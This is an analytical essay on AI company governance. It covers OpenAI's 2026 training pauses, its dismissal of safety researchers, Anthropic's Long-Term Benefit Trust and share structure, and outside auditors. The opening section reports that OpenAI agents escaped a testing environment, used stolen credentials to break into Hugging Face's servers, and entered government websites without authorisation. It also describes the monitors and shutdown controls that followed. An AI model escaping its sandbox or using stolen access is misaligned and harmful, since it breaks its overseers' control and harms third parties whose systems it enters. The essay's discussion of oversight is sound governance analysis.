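### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

If commercial interests had gained complete control of OpenAI, its managers would probably resist any safety measure that delayed a product. Events in 2026 tested this prediction.

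In July OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Under rules announced at the same time, automated monitors are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or test.

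Jakub Pachocki resigned in protest when the board dismissed Altman, and later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. He publicly defended the new approach, so at least some of the people who benefited from the board's defeat cared about safety.

A second pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and ran from 20 September to 1 October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes OpenAI as saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

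OpenAI then began to introduce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Regulators expect them in industries such as nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so they were not yet a working requirement.

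By November, OpenAI had firmer controls. It now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically halts the work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

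No public evidence shows that the 2023 board imposed a constraint as strict as this pause, so safety constraints did not end when the old directors left. But the pause is weak evidence against commercial control if the company also had a business reason to pause. Customers will not trust agents that break into other companies' servers. In early September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui reported. Pausing some training may have freed computers for paying customers, which would have reduced the pause's cost to the company.

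OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face break-in better fits the view that the dismissal strengthened commercial control. On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about two employees who had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from the New York Times, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. If this account is accurate, OpenAI put commercial deadlines ahead of proper monitoring until an accident made that harder to defend.

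### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October, as the September pause ended, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. OpenAI called the violations a breach of trust and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

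The researchers responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, but did not accuse OpenAI of retaliation in it. Balesni made that accusation on X, where he wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News.

The letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives a different explanation for each case. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He later said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still tell from a model's written reasoning what it is trying to do. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this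 work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

OpenAI reportedly also checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. Constantin reports that the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Disappearing messages make this denial hard to check but do not show that it is false. Sutskever also used a disappearing message to send his 2023 memo to OpenAI's own directors, because he feared a leak.

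OpenAI says the rules were clear. The researchers say that the investigation "was without precedent" and that managers were still writing the relevant policies while it was going on. OpenAI could settle part of this disagreement by publishing the policies and their dates. Until it does, a real breach and an unusually harsh response to inconvenient people are both possible, and the explanation may differ across the three cases.

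The firings may discourage other employees from raising concerns, whatever OpenAI's motive was. A researcher who sees colleagues lose their jobs over contacts with outside experts has good reason to avoid such contacts if she doesn't know which ones are allowed. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the case as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so has a side in the dispute, but this part of the argument does not depend on whether the firings were retaliation.

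One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use their firing to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI chose METR as one of four outside groups whose staff would assess its safety work from inside the company.

### Who can impose restraints on OpenAI

Management could have declined to do most of this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of its rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders "can approve or reject" them. A board committee oversees those decisions. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting its safety rules in August, so it decides much of what is in the rules it has to follow.

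On 12 September Altman made a voluntary promise that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but the programme OpenAI announced in November gave them much less, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessor groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors from one group, Apollo Research, have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

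OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. That is a reasonable defence of a pilot programme, but a pilot programme is not what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, especially "when no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". OpenAI's related commitments to the White House were also voluntary.

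Members of Congress had even less control over the September pause. In their letter of 29 October, twenty legislators asked OpenAI to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight. By OpenAI's later account, it had ended the pause four weeks earlier, and the legislators had no power to make it pause again.

The law imposes some duties that management cannot waive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. Its procedures cover released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might escape human oversight. But California's law mainly requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so the developer still chooses much of the content.

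The Foundation's safety committee is the only body inside OpenAI with a documented right to stop a release against management's wishes. Management announced and explained the 2026 measures, and it is not publicly known whether the committee pressed for any of them. If Kolter and Christiano privately insisted on the September pause, management's decision to pause was less voluntary than it appeared.

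A restraint is also more likely to last when management consents to it. If Altman supports a pause, nobody has to fear that he will take the staff to Microsoft. If the committee halted an important model over his objection, it would need employees to accept the decision, just as the directors needed them to accept his dismissal in 2023. Employees might be more willing now. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of them signed a 2026 petition called Pacing the Frontier, though nobody had asked them to choose between slower development and their chief executive.

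## What the case implies for seeking influence through governance

The four directors used their strongest power once and lost. People deciding whether to seek a board seat at an AI company, or to fund someone who does, have to judge how much that one defeat should change their minds.

### How much one case can show

Suppose that before November 2023 a donor saw a 50 per cent chance that boards like OpenAI's could constrain an AI lab. She estimates that if they can, this board still had a 30 per cent chance of having to reverse itself, because even strong boards sometimes lose. If they cannot, the chance was 90 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the reversal lowers her initial 50 per cent estimate to 0.5 × 0.3 divided by (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 25 per cent.

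Then she reads that the directors acted without a full inquiry, a committed successor or a proper explanation. She decides that a board making those mistakes had a 70 per cent chance of losing, rather than 30, even if boards can constrain a lab. With that change, her belief that boards can constrain a lab falls only to about 44 per cent. Someone who thinks a board making those mistakes had a 90 per cent chance of losing either way should stay at 50 per cent.

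She would learn far more from a well-prepared attempt. Suppose her belief is at 44 per cent when a careful board at another lab dismisses its chief executive, so that her original estimates of 30 and 90 per cent apply. Her belief would fall to about 21 per cent if that dismissal were also reversed, and rise to about 84 per cent if it lasted.

The cases that outsiders hear about are also a poor sample. If a director objects to a plan in private and either the chief executive drops it or the director gives in, there is no crisis to study. Nobody outside the companies knows which happens more often.

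Dismissing a popular chief executive is about the hardest decision a board can ask its staff to accept. A month's delay to a release, or a demand to see test results, is much easier to accept. Sam Altman's reinstatement is therefore weaker evidence that a board can't use these smaller powers than that it can't dismiss a chief executive.

### Laws instead of board seats

Toner and McCauley concluded that governments have to regulate AI companies because self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure for profit. The best argument for their position is that OpenAI's staff could escape the board's decision in 2023 by moving to Microsoft, but could not have escaped a national law that way, because Microsoft would have had to obey it too. A law that covers every developer in a country also removes one reason for investors to prefer the least careful company.

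But such a law has to exist, and soon. California's law on frontier AI lets developers write much of their own safety frameworks. Christiano thinks AI could fully automate AI research in anywhere from several months to several years. If the shorter estimates are right, a law that takes three years to pass and enforce may come too late. Laws would make board seats less important in a conflict, but the seats would still be useful because a regulator has to learn what is happening inside a company, and people with access to its staff and records can help.

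### Seats with better preparation

Christiano has taken a board seat, knowing how the last attempt to use one against management ended. He thinks that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take domestic and international coordination, but that developers can do a lot in the meantime by improving their safeguards, slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence about the risks and working towards common standards. He wrote that he was joining because "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk".

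That argument depends on OpenAI's leaders wanting help and acting on good advice, much as Open Philanthropy hoped they would when it made its grant in 2017. It does not require him to win a fight with Altman. The events of November 2023 are weak evidence against holding a board seat to give such help, and much stronger evidence against holding one in the expectation of overruling management.

Directors have to prepare for a conflict with the chief executive before it starts. The four directors feared that Altman would hear about any inquiry and use the time to break up their majority. If the board had already been interviewing senior staff every year, keeping its own lawyer and regularly updating a list of possible successors, the directors could have done these things without revealing that they had lost confidence in him. Directors can ask for such arrangements when the company is recruiting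 them.

But a chief executive who dislikes oversight may resist even that. A seat also has a drawback even when nothing goes wrong, because the director's reputation makes the company look safer. Christiano wrote that his joining was not an endorsement. Still, Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) reported the appointment as OpenAI faced renewed scrutiny over its safety procedures, and some readers will have found it reassuring whatever he intended. The seat is worth that drawback only if he can change important decisions.

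### Open criticism instead of manoeuvring

Effective altruists began arguing online about their part in the crisis before it was over. One participant described the movement's approach to OpenAI as playing politics. In this account, effective altruists had given Altman money and credibility in return for a board seat, without good enough reason to trust him, and had then mostly refrained from criticising him. Toner had even apologised for mild criticism in an academic paper. The board then dismissed Altman without warning.

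The case for open criticism is that it would have made the dismissal easier to understand. If the directors' allies had spent years saying publicly what worried them about OpenAI, employees could have compared the board's decision with those complaints. Instead, the decision came from people who had said little, and many employees took it for a plot. Critics also don't need a majority, and a vote can't stop them from speaking.

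The participant did not settle on this conclusion. Perhaps effective altruists should have been more principled or better at politics, or perhaps they were in a weak position and did about as well as anyone could expect.

Open criticism can attract attention quickly, but attention does not determine whether a company releases a model. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 to protest against what he considered irresponsible AI development, and Ammon News mentioned him in its report on Christiano two days later.

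Being both a critic and a director is also difficult. Directors have to keep the company's confidences, and Toner's paper was enough to make Altman seek her removal. Most people will have to choose one role, but a movement can have people in both. The group that fared worst in 2023 had power inside the company but almost no public record of why it might use that power.

### Employees as the real check

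OpenAI's staff forced the board to reverse itself within days, which no investor could do. One might reasonably conclude that people who want a safer AI company should try to persuade its employees instead of its directors. Researchers know more about the models than any outside director, are hard to replace, and can refuse to work without any formal authority. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed Pacing the Frontier were using this kind of influence, though few people defend it as a complete strategy.

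A company can dismiss the few employees who organise the others. Employees' financial interests are a larger problem. In 2023, supporting Altman also protected the value of their shares, while slowing down an important model would probably reduce it. Each employee would bear part of that cost, but most of the benefit of a slower release would go to people outside the company.

Employees are most likely to restrain a company when they distrust its leaders or fear its next product. They are a poor defence against a gradual decline in standards, because there may be no single decision for them to refuse. But a board's decision is unlikely to last if most employees oppose it, so directors need to win over at least some of them.

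### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

INSEAD Knowledge's article on the crisis, among others, concluded that OpenAI's structure was badly designed and that a better one could hold. The best argument for this view is that founders can bind a company early, while they still agree and before investors and staff have large sums at stake. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most developed attempt to do this at a leading AI company.

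The trust predates the crisis. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design it as Anthropic's lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* three weeks before Altman's dismissal. By their account, Anthropic's founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful while the companies building it faced few outside limits. The founders also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led commercially, so they wanted a structure that committed the company to its mission and still let investors profit.

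#### Who elects whom

The trust has five trustees, who serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Anthropic (2026) emphasises that the trustees hold no shares in the company.

The trustees elect directors to supervise Anthropic's management but do not run the company themselves. At first the trust chose one of five directors. Its share grew over time and as the company raised money, and it now chooses four of seven. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust can also remove the directors it elects.

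The same filing disclosed a new power for the seven co-founders. A company they own together holds a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. New stock cannot dilute this share, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company together. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of that stake, which would not reduce the group's control.

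| Shareholder | Class of share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | T | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders together | F | 50.1% on general matters, including the other three directors |
| Public investors and other holders of ordinary shares | A | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Certain limited matters only |
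| Amazon, Google and other business partners | N | None, except where the law requires |

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained at their company for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Companies have often used this arrangement to make hostile takeovers harder. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's influence should grow when the founders leave.

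#### What the trustees can do

Citing the filing, Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Their main power is to choose directors. They can request information and resources from the company, which may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' confidential data. They also get advance notice of certain decisions. These include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

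It is less clear who at Anthropic has final authority over releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Since October 2026 the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have been Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. They are experienced and well regarded, but none has made AI safety the main subject of their career. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trust had a closer link to effective altruism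 when Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was a trustee. When he left, Anthropic published a statement in which he praised its leaders.

The fifth seat became vacant in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left it to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees who might later want such a job have a reason to avoid quarrels with the company's management, even if they own no shares, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar had been lenient with the company.

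A vacancy on the board itself caused a more immediate problem. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by early October, so the trust went at least four months without the majority it had a right to. loops found that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties under the rules then in force, so the trust's three remaining directors could not outvote the three chosen by shareholders. In a vote on his own dismissal, Amodei would presumably have had a conflict of interest and lost the right to break a tie. But if he could still cast his ordinary vote, a tie would have left him in his job.

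#### Who can change the rules

In 2023 Morley and colleagues listed three ways to make important changes to the trust. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. Until the trust gained its majority on the board, the trustees and directors could also agree on one. Finally, a large enough majority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees. Morley and colleagues called this last route a "failsafe" against the trustees and said the required majority would grow over time.

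Critics focused on the failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. A later reading of the company's charter was more favourable to the trust. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, some changes needed the support of at least 75 per cent of the board, so the trust's appointees could have blocked them once they made up a majority of the directors.

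Anthropic amended the charter in September 2026. loops found nothing in the new version that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. A few weeks later, after reading Anthropic's filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Overruling the trust may be one of the "limited matters" on which employees can vote.

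If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff could use their votes in a conflict with the trustees, a legal power that OpenAI's founders and staff never had. In 2023 Altman's supporters had to threaten to leave before OpenAI's directors would give way. Being able to vote would make a conflict less likely to destroy the company, but it would also make the trustees easier to defeat.

### Whether the trust could win a conflict like OpenAI's

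If the trustees came to believe that Amodei was misleading them about safety and wanted to remove him, they would first need four directors who agreed. They could replace any of the directors they had chosen who refused. The four could then dismiss Amodei by four votes to three, but the trustees would then face the same forces that defeated OpenAI's board.

Anthropic's staff have far more money at stake than OpenAI's did. Before the company went public, Reuters reported an expected value of $1.5 trillion. At that price, a 0.01% stake would be worth $150 million, compared with $8.6 million at OpenAI in November 2023. If Amodei's dismissal cut the share price by a tenth, an employee with that stake would lose $15 million on paper. But employees of a public company can sell their shares on the stock exchange once any temporary restrictions end, so they would not need Amodei to return to rescue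 a sale, as many OpenAI employees needed Altman to.

Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes in Anthropic, but Microsoft's power over OpenAI did not come from votes. Both are rich enough to hire Anthropic's researchers, and Google already runs a leading AI lab. With two large partners, Anthropic may have more room to bargain than OpenAI had with Microsoft. But Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand. A board that wanted to slow the company down would still have to find the money to meet those commitments.

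Amodei's position is also stronger than Altman's was. Altman had no special shares, and his co-founder Sutskever voted against him. Amodei and six co-founders, including his sister, together control a majority vote. They could elect three hostile directors, oppose the trustees publicly and perhaps, with the employees, change the trust itself. Four votes to dismiss Amodei would be legally valid, as the OpenAI directors' votes were, but his dismissal might not last any longer than Altman's did.

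The trustees do have some advantages. They are not Anthropic's directors, so they can change the board one seat at a time over a year or more, without announcing a crisis. The directors they have chosen include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, so these directors have more experience of large companies than OpenAI's outside directors had. The founders might also disagree, and if most of them cannot agree on how to cast their special vote, it follows the vote of the ordinary shares.

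The trust would probably lose to united founders backed by the staff. It would have a much better chance if the founders were divided or the trustees had evidence that convinced employees.

### Restraint that founders choose

Anthropic's founders have protected themselves well against investors. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that holders of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. If Amodei decided to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, shareholders could complain or sell, but they could not vote him out. For someone who trusts the founders, this arrangement is better than an ordinary company's.

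The founders' special share protects a chief executive from investors, so it does not address the problem of OpenAI's directors, who wanted to restrain one. A founder can reverse a restraint he has chosen for himself, and is most likely to do so when it becomes expensive, which may be when it is most needed. The share makes such restraint easier both to maintain and to abandon, because outsiders have little power to prevent either.

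The trust is the part of the structure that could constrain the founders. They designed it, the company chose its first trustees, and the trustees have to consult the chief executive about new ones. The trust could still bind the founders, since people often set up rules that later bind them. But the evidence for this would be a decision that the founders opposed and still obeyed, which a long period of agreement between trustees and founders cannot provide.

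A prospective director also cannot infer from OpenAI's pause in September 2026 whether the Foundation's safety committee could have imposed one that Altman did not want.

### Attorneys general and auditors

Employees cannot defeat an outside body by moving to a competitor, which gives it one clear advantage over a board in a conflict. But outside bodies differ in how much they know about the company and what they can compel it to do.

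California's and Delaware's attorneys general can go to court, and OpenAI has made specific commitments to them. However, they learn about most problems late, and their staff don't specialize in testing AI models. They also have less legal leverage over Anthropic. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's trust can be enforced by the company and by stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. The trust exists to benefit humanity, but by their account nobody can sue solely on the public's behalf.

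Auditors could know much more about the models. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026. Officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates for keeping their promises, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to create an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

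A good auditor would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. The auditor could have checked whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review and reported the answer to every director. The directors could then have shown Murati, Nadella and the staff the auditor's findings, which would have been better evidence than their own word.

But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord does not bind the companies, and Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026) reports that it carries no penalty for missing a deadline. Each company will hire its own auditor, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to please the company. Financial auditors face the same temptation, so US law requires a listed company's independent directors, not its management, to appoint and oversee them.

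Auditors of AI models will need a similar rule if they are to inform a board that has fallen out with management. They should report to outside directors, and management should not be able to dismiss them or decide which employees they may interview. The strongest arrangement would also let them take serious findings to an attorney general or another regulator, who has the power to act on the findings but lacks the technical knowledge to produce them.

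### What a governance right needs to hold in a conflict

A person offered a board seat, or a foundation about to pay for one, can check six conditions in advance. OpenAI's directors lacked most of them in November 2023.

1. **Information.** Directors need to learn about models, tests and accidents from people who do not answer only to the chief executive. Private meetings with safety staff and an auditor who reports to the board would both help. Without such sources, directors may not know that there is a conflict until they have lost it.

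2. **A usable majority.** The votes have to exist and stay together under pressure. OpenAI's four directors had a majority only if nobody changed sides, and Sutskever did so within days. At Anthropic, the trust's majority depended on its filling an empty seat. A margin of one vote is too small for a decision that will make every director's life unpleasant for weeks.

3. **A credible successor.** Someone has to agree to run the company knowing why the job is vacant, and the staff have to be willing to work for that person. Murati met the second requirement but not the first.

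4. **Staff support.** The directors do not need most employees to be pleased. They need enough of the people who build and run the models to stay while the rest decide what to do. Those people are more likely to stay if they have heard specific reasons from someone they trust.

5. **Independence from the funder.** The company has to be able to pay its staff and run its computers for some months if its biggest partner objects. A contract could oblige the partner to keep supplying computing power after a change of chief executive. It would be much harder to stop the partner from hiring people who want to leave.

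6. **Outside enforcement.** Someone beyond the company's reach has to be able to make management respect the directors' decision. This could be a court, an attorney general or a regulator whose rules also apply to competitors.

Meeting all six conditions at once is hard. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 26 per cent of the time. In practice they affect one another. A respected successor wins over some of the staff, and good information makes it easier to keep a majority together. Strong enforcement can also partly make up for weak staff support, since employees gain less by leaving if every other company has to follow the same rule.

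Halting a release requires less of a committee than dismissing a chief executive. The committee does not have to find a replacement, and most of the staff can carry on with other work during the delay. It still needs accurate information, enough votes and some way to stop management from releasing the model anyway. These lighter requirements are a good reason to seek a specific power to delay releases before relying on a general power to dismiss the chief executive.
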